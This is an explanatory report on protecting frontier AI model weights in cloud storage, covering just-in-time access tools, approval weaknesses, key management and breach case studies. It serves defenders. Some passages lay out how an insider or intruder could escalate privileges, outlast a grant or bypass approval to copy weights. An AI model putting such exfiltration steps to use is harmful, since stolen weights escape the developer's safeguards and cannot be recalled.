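# Privileged and just-in-time access to stored AI model weights

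## What are stored model weights, and who can reach them?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A program that loads them and implements the model's layer structure can run the model. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, keep the weights of their closed models as encrypted files in cloud storage, which someone must administer. Privileged access is the ability to read those files, use the keys that decrypt them, or change who may do either. Traditionally, staff whose work requires this access have it all the time. Under just-in-time access, also called on-request access, a person requests it, receives it for a set period and loses it automatically when the period ends.

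### The file, and what a copy is worth

A large training run lasts weeks or months, and the training program saves its state at intervals so that a hardware failure does not destroy the work. Each saved state is called a checkpoint. Besides the weights, it usually holds working data that the training algorithm needs to resume, which can make it several times larger than the weights alone. A weight file leaves out that working data, and servers load it to run the finished model. The difference hardly matters to a thief, since any late checkpoint contains a usable model.

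A model with one trillion weights takes up about 1 terabyte (TB) if each weight is stored in 8 bits (one byte), about 2 TB at 16 bits, and about half a terabyte at 4 bits. A terabyte fits on one consumer hard drive. Copying it takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, and about 22 hours over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection.

Model weights are small enough to steal, but large enough that some defenders rely on noticing the copying. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, a May 2025 announcement by the developer of the Claude models, describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, so that a bulk copy takes long enough for someone to catch it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, advises setting such limits as if the weights' "effective" size were at least ten times smaller than their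 size in memory. A thief could copy only 4 bits of each weight and still have a model that performs decently, and for some designs a quarter of the weights might be dangerous.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the main expense, which is training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief would still need computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) in 2024. They would also need the model's architecture, which they might work out from the structure of the weights.

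Someone who copied the weights from storage would get the model without most of the developer's safeguards. Many of those safeguards are separate programs that screen what users type and what the model answers, along with the monitoring of customer accounts. For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* documentation, Fable 5 (2026) has the "same underlying model weights" as Mythos 5 (2026). Fable 5 is generally available and has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also describes one model in two forms.

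Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. These are weak protection against someone who has the file. Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, pointed out that a thief can remove safety training by training the model a little further. The owner also cannot recall a copy. Anthropic made that point in 2026 about weights that developers publish on purpose, and it applies equally to leaked weights. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; its notes refer to a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

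### Where the copies are, and who can read them

A checkpoint starts in the memory of the training cluster, a large group of machines working on one job. The researchers who run the job and the administrators of the machines can usually read it. The training program also has access under a workload identity, an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. Anyone who can run their own code under that account can therefore read whatever the account can read, even if the code doesn't look like a copying tool. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight by its position. Someone who calls it enough times can copy the whole model.

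The program writes the checkpoint from the cluster to a bucket, a named container in cloud storage with its own access rules. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) reports that, as of June that year, OpenAI ran its research systems on Microsoft's Azure cloud, kept weights in Azure "storage accounts" (which hold what other clouds call buckets), and used Microsoft's Entra ID to verify the identity of each person or program. Researchers read from such storage to test a model or train it further. Storage administrators set its access rules and can often read the contents too.

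Encryption introduces key administrators, who run the key management system (KMS), which holds the decryption keys and controls who may use them. An attacker needs both the encrypted file and the key, but how far these form separate barriers depends on who controls each. RAND's interviewees worried that some people can bypass this separation. They said that even in systems with several layers of defence, certain individuals in operations, the legal department or law enforcement may have emergency access to all the relevant keys. RAND adds that some of these departments lack technical skills and are easier targets.

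The cloud provider's staff run the underlying machines and often the key management service (KMS) too. Whether they can reach a customer's weights in practice depends on the provider's internal controls, and people disagree about how seriously to take that threat.

Copies of the weights then accumulate in other places. The storage service may replicate the bucket to a second region, a backup system may keep older versions, and a researcher may copy a checkpoint to a more convenient place for an experiment. Each copy falls under the access rules of its new location, so backup administrators or colleagues on another project may be able to read it even if they have no access to the original. RAND lists less secure copies as a separate route of attack, including checkpoints left over from training and forgotten "temporary" copies. The precedents it cites come from outside AI. In one, attackers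 reached Uber's user data through database backups in a less secure environment that the company did not use for live operations. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops, a practice she expected developers to scale back.

The weights finally reach the inference servers, the machines that run the finished model for users. A deployment pipeline, an automated system that builds and installs software, typically delivers either the weights or the settings that specify where the servers should fetch them. The pipeline needs its own credentials to do this, and anyone who can edit or trigger it may be able to use them. OpenAI gave this as its reason for restricting who can create, access and trigger its infrastructure pipelines.

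The weights have to be in usable form on the server while the model runs, so an administrator with full control of the machine could read them. OpenAI's *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI* proposes keeping the weights encrypted until they are on the graphics processor (GPU), which would help if an attacker had taken over the host machine or the storage. Some servers belong to other companies that offer the model to their own customers, and staff at those companies could also read the weights. People who only send prompts receive the model's output and have no access to the weights file.

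### Reading the weights and changing who may read them

A list of everyone with permission to read the bucket leaves out some of the most powerful people. Suppose an identity administrator, whose job is to create accounts and assign roles, has no permission to read any weights. The administrator can still obtain them:

1. Assign the role "may read this bucket" to some account: a second account of their own, a dormant one, or the workload identity of a program they control.
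2. Give the same account permission to use the decryption key, if the identity system governs the KMS too.
3. Sign in as that account and download the file.
4. Remove both permissions.

The administrator's own account never held read permission. The administrator could also add the account to a group that already has access, or reset the password and second login factor of a colleague who does. An outsider who takes over the administrator's account can do the same things. The full report that accompanied Anthropic's May 2025 announcement lists six routes of attack, including "privilege escalation", in which someone with legitimate but limited access expands it until it reaches the weights.

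Duties differ from company to company, but a typical division looks like this:

| Who | Can read the weights directly? | Can change who reads them? |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Yes, where the work needs it | Usually not |
| Storage administrator | Often | Yes, through the bucket's rules, replicas and backups |
| Key administrator | Not without access to the bucket | Yes, by choosing who may decrypt |
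| Identity administrator | No | Yes, through any account's roles and groups |
| Deployment pipeline | Often | Yes, if it also applies access settings |
| Training job or inference server | Yes | Normally not |
| Cloud provider's staff | Depends on the provider's controls | Depends on the provider's controls |

The pipeline's entry in the last column is easy to overlook. OpenAI keeps its infrastructure configuration as code, and its pipelines enforce that configuration several times a day. In such a system, anyone who can change the code can change the access rules without opening an administrator's console, so OpenAI has good reason to require more than one person to approve such changes. Similarly, RAND's "sensitive interactions" include both direct access to the weights and any code or configuration that affects the system's security.

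Some experts whom RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Both positions require a count of the people with access, and counting only those who can read the weights gives too low a number. The count should also include anyone who can grant read access or make someone an administrator.

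### Standing privilege, eligibility and grants

Suppose an engineer copies a new checkpoint to the inference servers twice a month. If her account can read the bucket at all times, she has a *standing privilege*, which remains active when she is off work or someone steals her laptop. With *on-request access*, her account normally cannot read the bucket, but she has *eligibility*, the right to request access. Each approved request produces a *grant*, which covers one privilege for a limited time. If each grant lasts two hours, her account can read the weights for 4 hours in a 30-day month instead of all 720.

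Eligibility for access is still useful to an attacker. Anthropic's policy accordingly classes an employee who "can request time-limited access" to systems that process weights as a "sophisticated insider", the same category as an employee with persistent access. A "basic insider" has no persistent access and cannot request time-limited access. On-request access shortens the time a privilege exists, but the list of people who may request it needs as much care as a list of people who hold it.

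### Stolen accounts, dishonest employees and mistakes

Privileged access management, the general name for controls of this kind, addresses three situations. The one people most often picture is an outsider using an employee's account. According to RAND, the attackers who breached the password manager LastPass exploited old media software on an employee's personal computer, although a fix had existed for more than two years. They recorded the employee's keystrokes and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. They could do anything the employee's account could do. If that access had required a fresh request, they would have had to make one and perhaps explain it to one of the employee's colleagues.

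A dishonest employee can misuse their own access without stealing a password. Thiergart gives the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. RAND argues that recruiting such a person is easier than it sounds, because the recruiter can lie about who they are and what they want. A foreign intelligence agent might, for example, offer a plan for slowing AI down to an employee who thinks it is advancing too fast. A time limit on access does little to stop an employee who has a plausible reason to ask for it, so protection depends more on the second person who approves the request and on the records that remain afterwards.

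People can expose weights by mistake, before any attacker is involved. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data because an Azure access token gave access to more than its creator intended. The data, equal in size to dozens of copies of a 1 TB model, included backups of employees' workstations with passwords and keys. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people who mean no harm. An engineer who has no privileged access when they make a mistake can do less damage, but a token like Microsoft's works for anyone who finds it until it expires or someone revokes it.

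RAND's report also defines the scale that developers and their critics now use to measure how well weights are protected. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are based on the attackers a system should be able to stop: amateurs at SL1, professional but opportunistic hackers at SL2, criminal syndicates and insiders at SL3, most operations by leading state-backed groups at SL4, and the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach, and in May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3. Protection against dishonest employees is required only from SL3 upwards, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system that has only reached SL2.

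## How does on-request access replace standing privilege?

The engineer who copies a checkpoint to the inference servers twice a month could request access each time, and the big cloud providers all offer tools for this. Microsoft sells Privileged Identity Management as part of its Entra identity service, and Google Cloud has Privileged Access Manager. Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes TEAM (temporary elevated access management), a program that customers install and maintain themselves. AWS also lists products it has validated from other vendors, such as CyberArk and Okta, in *Temporary elevated access for Amazon Web Services accounts*.

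### The life of a grant

An administrator must first decide who is eligible to request access. Google stores this decision as an "entitlement", which, according to Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview*, sets out who may ask, which roles they would receive, how long a grant can last, and whether they must give a reason or get approval. In TEAM, eligibility can follow from group membership, so someone who joins the group can request access straight away.

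When the checkpoint is ready, the engineer submits a request that states which role she needs, where, for how long and why. She may also have to enter a ticket number from the company's work-tracking system. Neither Microsoft nor AWS checks that the ticket exists. Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* describes the field as information only, and AWS's *Temporary elevated access management with IAM Identity Center* says that TEAM keeps the number for audits. An intruder could therefore enter any number, and the approver would have to look it up to notice.

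The engineer should then prove her identity again, in case someone else is using her open session. Microsoft's product may not prompt her to do so if the administrator only requires multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) and she already passed that check earlier in the session. To force a fresh sign-in, the administrator has to write a separate access policy and set its sign-in frequency to "every time". Even then, one sign-in covers any other role she activates in the next ten minutes.

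A second person then reviews the request, a step known as multi-party approval. Anthropic calls it two-party control, and OpenAI handles it through an internal service named AccessManager. TEAM never lets people approve their own requests. Microsoft requires at least one approver once a company turns approval on, and recommends naming at least two. The second approver is only a backup, because the first to answer decides and administrators cannot require two approvals, according to Microsoft's *Lab 26*, a training exercise on identity-administration roles. Google's product can require up to five approvals at each of two successive levels, and a single refusal ends the request. Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager* describes the two-level version as a preview feature that needs a paid security tier.

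Once the approver agrees, Microsoft's product activates the role on the engineer's account. Google's product adds an entry with an end time to the access policy of the relevant project, folder or organisation. TEAM links her identity to a set of permissions in one AWS account, where she opens a session and receives temporary credentials, which AWS accepts until a stated time. After copying the checkpoint, she can end the grant early in Google's product or TEAM.

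When the time runs out, the software removes the access it added and keeps a record. TEAM shows auditors each request alongside that session's activity, taken from CloudTrail, AWS's activity log. Google deletes a grant from Privileged Access Manager 30 days after it ends, so anyone investigating a theft months later will need the log entries, which Google keeps for a separate retention period.

The products differ most in how long a grant may last. TEAM has by far the highest limit. According to AWS's *TEAM Policies*, an administrator can allow grants of up to 8,000 hours, or about eleven months.

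| | Microsoft | Google Cloud | AWS (TEAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum grant length an administrator can set | 1 to 24 hours | 30 minutes to 7 days | 1 to 8,000 hours |
| Approvals | One; the first answer decides | Up to five at each of two levels | One, never from the requester |
| Can a company switch approval off? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What expiry removes | The active role | The role's entry in the access policy, after a short delay | The link between person, permissions and account; open sessions may continue |

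### What a time limit achieves

Suppose forty people have standing permission to read a storage bucket containing model weights. Count one privilege-hour for each hour that one account can read the weights. A year has 8,760 hours, so the group holds 40 × 8,760 = 350,400 privilege-hours a year. If the company moves to on-request access and each person receives twelve four-hour grants a year, the total falls to 40 × 12 × 4 = 1,920 privilege-hours, about 0.5% of the original figure.

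This is a fair measure of the risk from an intruder who breaks into an account at a random moment and has to act at once, but many intruders can wait. Suppose an intruder controls one account undetected for 30 days and can use any access it receives. The account's owner makes an average of one request every 30 days, at independent random times, and approvers grant them all. The number of grants in that period then follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. The chance of no grants is e⁻¹, or about 37%, so the intruder has about a 63% chance of getting at least one.

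Cutting grants from four hours to one removes three-quarters of the remaining privilege-hours but leaves the 63% chance unchanged, because the calculation doesn't depend on the length of a grant. How long the intruder goes undetected matters much more. On the same assumptions, the chance is about 3% for an intruder who goes undetected for one day and 95% for one who goes undetected for 90 days. The real chance may well be higher, because people who release a checkpoint on a monthly schedule will almost certainly make a request in any given month. Expiry therefore protects the weights fairly well if the company finds intruders within a day or so, but does little against an intruder who stays much longer.

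A four-hour grant also lasts far longer than the 13 minutes or so needed to copy a 1 TB model over a fast link. Limiting outgoing data makes expiry far more useful. At 100 megabits per second, an intruder could copy only 180 gigabytes (GB) during a four-hour grant, and would need six grants to copy the whole model.

The intruder may not have to wait for the owner to request access, since they could submit a request themselves. Approval can stop this if the approver contacts the owner or notices that the stated reason makes no sense. It doesn't help in the 63% scenario, where the owner makes an honest request, an approver rightly agrees, and the intruder uses the resulting access. To stop that, the company has to check which device is using the grant and keep the grant narrow so that it exposes as little as possible.

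Device checks are easy to get wrong. Microsoft lets a company require that people activate a role from a company-managed device, but once the role is active, it works on any device where the same account is signed in. An intruder who can sign in as an engineer could wait until she activates the role on her work laptop and then read the weights from their own computer. Microsoft suggests applying the device rule to the account at all times. This adds no waiting for researchers, but they can no longer work from a personal machine. The fix also fails if the intruder controls the work laptop, in which case narrow scope and limits on outgoing data have to contain the damage.

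### Approvals that stop nothing

The forty people in the example make 480 requests a year, or about two per working day. Nearly all of these requests will be honest, so an approver could approve every one unread for years without making a mistake. Shorter grants make approving without reading more likely because they add requests. If each four-hour job needs four one-hour grants, the 480 requests become 1,920.

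A useful request gives the approver details to check, including the checkpoint, the task, and a ticket opened by someone other than the requester. The approver should also know the work well enough to judge the reason given. Microsoft doesn't require approvers to hold any role on the system, so it's easy to choose someone independent, but that person may not understand the request. The security team can also test approvers by occasionally submitting a suspicious request.

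Careful approval makes researchers wait. If they wait half an hour on average, the forty of them lose 240 hours a year, or six hours each. That seems little time to give up to protect a frontier model, but some waits will be much longer. In Google's product, a request lapses if nobody answers within 24 hours, so someone who asks on a Friday evening may have to ask again on Monday. Google also lets people schedule a grant up to seven days ahead, which helps with planned work but not with urgent faults.

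A company can shorten the wait for access by waiving approval at inconvenient times. Emarsys, a marketing software company, requires sign-off from peers or managers during business hours but gives full access without approval during on-call hours, according to its *Privileged Access Management (PAM)*. An intruder who knows the policy can wait until on-call hours. Real emergencies need a faster route, but that route should have its own safeguards.

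Google also lets a program or an AI agent approve requests, for example by checking that the ticket cited in the request exists. This check takes seconds and would catch an invented ticket number, but not an attacker who can open a real ticket. Automated approval therefore suits low-risk roles better than permission to read weights.

Even careful approval fails if the requester and the approver work together. A dishonest employee may have a friend among the approvers, or an intruder may control two accounts. When one approval is enough, each additional approver makes collusion easier, because the requester needs only one accomplice and can tell them when to answer. The weakest arrangement is what AWS calls peer approval, in which requesters and approvers belong to the same group. If all forty people in the example can approve each other's requests, any two of them can work together to gain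 access to the weights.

A company can make collusion harder by taking approvers from a different team, picking one at random for each request, or requiring approvals from two departments. Google's two-level approval allows the two-department option, but second-level approvers receive the request only after the first level has agreed, so the delays add up. If each level takes half an hour, the forty researchers would lose 480 hours a year instead of 240.

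None of this restrains the people who run the approval system. In Microsoft's product, anyone with the Owner or User Access Administrator role on a resource can edit its role settings, including the approval requirement. Staff who manage the sign-in policies can remove the device and authentication checks, so Microsoft advises companies to treat them as highly privileged. In Google's product, anyone with the permissions to create an entitlement can also change the underlying access policy, so they could skip the whole process and give themselves the role. Changes to these settings therefore need a second person's approval as well. This mostly delays administrators, although a researcher waiting for a new entitlement will notice it too.

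### Temporary access that becomes permanent

People get onto an eligibility list when they join a project, and often nobody remembers to remove them when they leave. Counting privilege-hours won't reveal this. If the list in the example grows from forty people to eighty and the newcomers never ask for access, the total stays at 1,920 hours, but an intruder has twice as many accounts from which to submit a request. Groups make the problem harder to see. Google's product accepts up to 20 requesters in one entitlement, but any of them can be a group whose members all become eligible.

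The remedy is to make eligibility expire too. Microsoft lets administrators make eligibility permanent or give it an end date, which a company could set to the end of the project. In the forum discussion *How are you handling entitlement discovery in Google Cloud PAM at scale?*, the cloud engineer Damian Sztankowski describes a similar idea. His company manages the right to request access through a separate workflow, and on-call engineers can request only the entitlement meant for on-call work. However, people who return to a project after their eligibility has lapsed have to wait twice, first to become eligible and then for the grant.

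Long or repeated grants can bring standing access back even when the list is short. A single 8,000-hour grant in TEAM covers 91% of a year. In Google's product, someone with a seven-day limit could cover the whole year with 53 requests, scheduling each one before the last had ended. Microsoft also lets administrators make a role "active" from the start, either permanently or until an end date, so the holder never has to request it. As an end date approaches, the holder can ask for an extension.

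*Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026), by the security consultancy Compass Security, lists permanent active assignments among the weaknesses found in companies' Microsoft set-ups. It also reports that many companies set the maximum duration for highly privileged roles above four hours. Users can choose a shorter time, but they often leave the setting unchanged. If everyone in the example took Microsoft's maximum of 24 hours, the yearly total would rise from 1,920 privilege-hours to 11,520.

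A company can limit each person's hours of access per month and send any request beyond that to a more senior approver. A researcher will sometimes reach the limit in the middle of a long investigation and have to stop to explain why they need more time. If the same job needs access every day, it is better to automate it so that no person needs the permission, which is also AWS's general advice. Someone has to build and test the automation, and the program will need carefully limited access of its own.

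Credentials can also remain valid after the grant ends. TEAM controls when a person may open a session, but a separate setting controls how long the session lasts, so someone who opens one just before the grant ends can keep using it. According to AWS's *Understanding authentication sessions in IAM Identity Center*, when an administrator removes someone's access to an AWS account, that person can't start a new session, but an existing one can continue for up to 12 hours. The same is true if the administrator disables or deletes the user. AWS designed sessions this way so that long-running work would not stop unexpectedly.

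In the worst case, then, a four-hour grant lasts 16 hours. At 100 megabits per second, an intruder could copy 720 GB in that time instead of 180 GB. An intruder who first managed to compress a one-trillion-weight model to 4 bits per weight, or 500 GB, could copy the whole model under one grant.

AWS suggests limiting sessions to one hour if lingering access is a concern. Researchers would then have to open a new session every hour, and a copying job that takes longer might fail partway through. An emergency needs a faster method. AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* describes a "deny" policy that blocks a named user from all actions, even in an open session. The company has to prepare the policy in advance and keep the user blocked for at least 12 hours, or the old session will start working again. The policy doesn't affect honest researchers unless someone blocks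 one by mistake.

Google's product instead adds and removes entries in the access policy itself. Removals take time to spread through Google's systems. Google warns that the product may not work as expected if anyone edits those entries by hand or another program overwrites them. A common example is a tool that regularly resets all permissions to a stored list, which could delete a grant while the researcher is still using it.

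### Roles wider than the task

A short grant can do lasting harm if the role is too powerful. One example in Google's instructions for creating entitlements gives a user the storage administrator role across a whole project for up to two hours. With that role, an engineer who only needs to read one checkpoint could read every bucket in the project and change who else may read them. An intruder with the same grant could give another account permanent access, and the software would leave that permission in place when it removed the administrator role after two hours.

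Products make broad roles easy to grant because they are convenient. A single Google entitlement can contain up to 30 roles, and one created for a whole organisation applies to every project in it. TEAM limits each request to one account and one set of permissions. However, its approvers have authority over the whole account, so someone trusted to approve routine read access can also approve full administrative access to the same account.

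The remedy is to write narrow roles that match the task, such as permission to read one bucket, and to keep the power to change access rules in a separate role with stricter approval. Google lets requesters limit a grant to the roles and resources they need, although this depends on requesters choosing to do so. A company that wants tighter control in TEAM can put the weights in a separate AWS account with its own approvers. Narrow roles also slow research, because someone who discovers halfway through a task that they need a second bucket has to submit another request and wait again. The security team has to update the roles as projects change.

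### When attackers go after the access tool

A tool that grants people access always has the power to do so, so an attacker who controls the tool doesn't need to fool an approver. The December 2024 breach of the US Treasury shows how this can happen, although it involved remote technical support software, not a system for approving requests.

The Treasury used a cloud service from BeyondTrust, which sells privileged access management software, to give its staff remote technical support. In a letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee dated 30 December, the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024) reported that BeyondTrust had told it on 8 December that an attacker had obtained a key used to secure the service. The attacker used the key to override the service's security, gain remote access to some employees' workstations and reach unclassified documents that those employees kept.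 The Treasury attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

On 6 January 2025, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA said there was no indication that the breach had affected other federal agencies (CISA, 2025). On 17 January, the Treasury sanctioned Yin Kecheng, whom it described as a Shanghai-based "cyber actor" involved in the breach (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon*, 2025).

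BeyondTrust's investigators found that the attacker had exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to enter a system in one of BeyondTrust's AWS accounts, according to The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025). There the attacker found the key, which worked against a second AWS account, and used it to reset local passwords in the support service. The breach affected 17 customers. BeyondTrust said it affected none of the company's other products, according to WA SOC's *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025), a security notice from the government of Western Australia.

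The stolen key would still have worked even if the Treasury had required approval for every request its own staff made. This is one case, and nobody has suggested that the attacker was looking for anything like model weights. But it is good evidence that well-resourced attackers will target a supplier's access software to reach the supplier's customers, and frontier developers have to expect attackers of the same kind.

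Approval software can also have flaws. In March 2025 AWS disclosed one in TEAM that let a user alter a valid request and fake its approval. AWS's *Issue with Temporary elevated access management (TEAM)* (2025) advises customers to install version 1.2.2, which contains the fix. Customers run TEAM themselves, so each had to install the update. Until they did, a dishonest requester could bypass the approval step alone.

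Developers should therefore guard the access tool at least as closely as the weights it can unlock. AWS recommends running TEAM in a separate account that contains no unrelated programs and that very few people can enter. A developer can also limit which roles the tool can grant, so that an attacker who takes it over can't make themselves an administrator of everything. These measures have little effect on researchers' daily work, but an attack on the tool could disrupt it much more. The compromised BeyondTrust service went offline after the attack, and if a developer had to shut down its approval system, its researchers would have no normal way to reach the weights.

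## Why must the storage bucket and its encryption key be guarded separately?

An intruder who takes over the access tool, or who waits for an engineer to receive a grant, can do whatever the tool or the grant allows. Encryption can limit the damage. If opening the weights also requires permission to use a key, and the tool can't grant that permission, the download fails. This protection works only if different people control the bucket and the key, and if no readable copies of the weights exist elsewhere.

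### Two keys for one file

Cloud storage services commonly use *envelope encryption*, in which a data key encrypts the file and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays inside the key management system (KMS). On AWS, saving a checkpoint to the storage service, S3, takes four steps:

1. S3 asks the KMS for a data key.
2. The KMS generates one and sends it back in two forms, one readable and one encrypted under the master key.
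3. S3 encrypts the checkpoint with the readable data key and then removes that key from its memory.
4. S3 stores the encrypted data key with the encrypted checkpoint.

When a researcher downloads the checkpoint, S3 sends the encrypted data key to the KMS, which decrypts it with the master key and returns it. S3 then decrypts the checkpoint and sends it to the researcher. The KMS handles only the data key, which is a few dozen bytes long, so it doesn't have to process a terabyte of weights.

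The researcher needs permission both to read the file in the bucket and to decrypt with the master key. S3 also attaches the file's name to each KMS request, and decryption fails if it doesn't match the name attached during encryption. An optional setting lets S3 reuse a bucket-level key for a limited time, which cuts KMS request costs by up to 99%. Requests then include the bucket's name instead of the file's, so the KMS logs are less precise.

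### What default encryption leaves open

Since January 2023, AWS has automatically encrypted every new file in S3 with keys that S3 manages. This helps if someone steals a disk from a data centre, but does little against an intruder whose account can read the bucket, because S3 decrypts files for anyone with that permission. AWS says there is "no difference" in how such users access encrypted and unencrypted files. A developer that describes its stored weights as encrypted may therefore be relying only on this default.

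A company gets a second check by creating its own master key and deciding who may use it. If the storage team then opens the bucket to the wrong people, those people's downloads fail because they can't use the key. AWS also keeps a record of who used such a key. But anyone with access to both the bucket and the key can still read the weights, including a dishonest researcher or an intruder using a researcher's session.

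The second check can also disappear by accident. Google Cloud's *Separation of duties* recommends that only the cloud service's account be allowed to use keys that a customer manages. If the storage service decrypts files for anyone who can read the bucket, a person needs one permission instead of two. The key's administrators can still cut everyone off at once, but the key no longer protects the files if the bucket's access rules let someone in by mistake.

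Encrypting the weights before uploading them is one way to restore the check. AWS's *Amazon S3 Encryption Client concepts* describes software that does this with the same two-layer method. The storage service then holds only a file it can't decrypt, but every program that loads the weights needs the software and its own permission to use the key.

### Dividing the duties

Suppose five people administer the bucket and four administer the key, and each account has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year. If all nine people could do both jobs, the chance of an intruder getting at least one such account would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. With separate teams, the intruder needs an account from each, and the chance falls to (1 − 0.98⁵) × (1 − 0.98⁴), or about 0.7%. This assumes that the break-ins are independent, which understates the risk, because an intruder can use what they find in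 one team's systems to attack the other's.

AWS's *How to use KMS and IAM to enable independent security controls* shows how to create one role that manages the bucket, another that manages the key, and a third that uses both but manages neither. The bucket role can do anything in S3 except what a "deny" rule forbids, and that rule is meant to stop it from reading or writing files. On AWS, a deny rule overrides any rule that allows the same action, so giving the role more permissions later would not undo the denial.

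The example also contains a mistake that shows why the key matters. The deny rule lists only the bucket's name, but S3 checks permission to read a file against the file's name, so the rule as printed would not stop an administrator from requesting the weights. The download would still fail because the bucket role has no permission to use the key.

The table below assumes that the company controls the master key, names each of the key's users individually, and grants permission to use the key separately from permission to read the bucket. A researcher or inference server that works with the weights normally has both permissions and can read the weights without anyone else's involvement.

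| Role | What it can do alone | Who it needs to take the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket administrator | Change the bucket's access, backup and deletion rules | A key administrator or key user |
| Key administrator | Choose who may use the key; disable it or schedule its deletion | A bucket administrator or identity administrator |
| Key user | Decrypt data keys, but not reach the files | A bucket administrator or identity administrator |
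| Identity administrator | Give accounts permission to read the bucket | A key administrator or key user, or nobody if the key policy is loose |
| Log administrator | Switch off or delete records of access | Someone who can already read the weights, whose theft it could hide |

Whether an identity administrator can get in depends on the key policy, which lists who may do what with a key. According to AWS's *Default key policy*, a new key comes with a statement that lets the account's ordinary access policies grant full access to it. If a company keeps this default, an identity administrator needs no help from the bucket team or the key team, so having two teams does not really separate control of the bucket from control of the key. AWS also publishes a stricter statement that stops ordinary access policies from granting use of the key on their own.

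The stricter statement still leaves a gap, because a key policy often names a role, and an identity administrator who can put accounts into that role can still gain use of the key. The company can close the gap with an organisation-wide deny rule that stops anyone outside a small security team from changing the role. On AWS, administrators of an individual account can't remove this rule, but whoever runs the organisation's management account can.

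Key administrators need similar attention. AWS's standard permissions don't let these administrators decrypt anything, but do let them edit the key policy to give themselves or someone else that power. People who manage a key's tags, the labels companies use to organise their resources, may also be able to grant decryption access, because access rules can depend on tags. The standard permissions also expand automatically when AWS adds new operations, unless the company replaces them with a fixed list. Changes to a key policy therefore need multi-party approval as much as requests to read the weights do.

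Google Cloud's *Best practices for using CMEKs* (customer-managed encryption keys) recommends keeping keys in a separate project, with different people in charge of the projects that use them. Google Cloud also has a tool that flags anyone, including a project's owner, who can both administer and use the same key. A compliance check described in Powerpipe's *Ensure that Separation of duties is enforced while assigning KMS related roles* applies a similar rule to individual users. These checks are worth running, but they look for one account with both powers, so they won't catch a key administrator who uses the key through a second account or an accomplice.

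### Losing the key

A strict key policy makes it easier to lock everyone out. In AWS's example, the policy names only one user. If someone deletes that user, nobody can manage the key, and the company has to ask AWS Support for help. The default statement reduces this risk by leaving control with the account's administrators, including its root user, the owner login kept for emergencies. Naming two administrators for the key from the start also helps, but gives the company one more account to protect.

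A key administrator can also make the weights unusable without touching the bucket. Once they disable the key, servers can't load the weights until someone enables it again. Deleting the key makes any weights encrypted under it permanently unreadable. AWS makes administrators schedule a deletion 7 to 30 days ahead and lets them cancel it during that time.

The key doesn't work during the waiting period before it is deleted, so a company would soon notice the problem if it used the model daily. It might not notice if the model were archived and nobody loaded it. AWS lets companies prevent key administrators from deleting keys, which seems sensible for a model that cost $100 million to train. A backup encrypted under a second key also protects against loss, but it gives thieves another copy to target.

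### Three secrets in two break-ins

The 2022 breach of the password manager LastPass shows how secrets that a company stores separately can still fall to one intruder. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later fined the company about £1.2 million. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), LastPass kept backups of its customer database in S3 buckets, and anyone who wanted to download a readable copy needed three secrets:

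- an AWS access key, which gave access to the bucket;
- a storage key, which LastPass kept in encrypted form in a code repository;
- a decryption key, which unlocked the storage key.

In August 2022 an intruder used a developer's company laptop to copy 14 of LastPass's roughly 200 code repositories, and so obtained the encrypted storage key. LastPass replaced its AWS access keys between 16 and 18 August. It believed the storage key was still safe because the decryption key was kept separately, in the company password vaults of four senior employees.

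One of those four was the engineer whose home computer the attackers had infected. That engineer's vault held both the decryption key and an AWS access key. The intruder first got into the vault on 12 August and went back on 19, 20 and 22 August, after LastPass had replaced the access keys. AWS's logs show the intruder copying the backups between 19 August and 22 September. The first alert about this activity came on 15 October, more than three weeks after the copying ended.

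LastPass's own advisory gives the same number, referring to "one of the four DevOps engineers" with access to the decryption keys, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. (DevOps engineers run the systems that build and operate software.) However, MyTechDecisions reports that the keys were also in a system that coordinated the backups. Anyone who administered that system may have been able to get them too, so four could be an undercount.

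Four is well below the "low tens" that some of RAND's experts wanted for model weights. The small number didn't help much, because one person's vault held two of the three secrets and the intruder already had the third. The two break-ins weren't independent either. In Toubba (2023), in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions*, LastPass's chief executive reported that the attacker used information from the first to choose targets for the second. (The ICO could not confirm that the same attacker was behind both.)

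The attacker also stole a LastPass backup of the database behind customers' second login factors. The company had encrypted the backup and stored the decryption key separately, but the attacker stole the key too.

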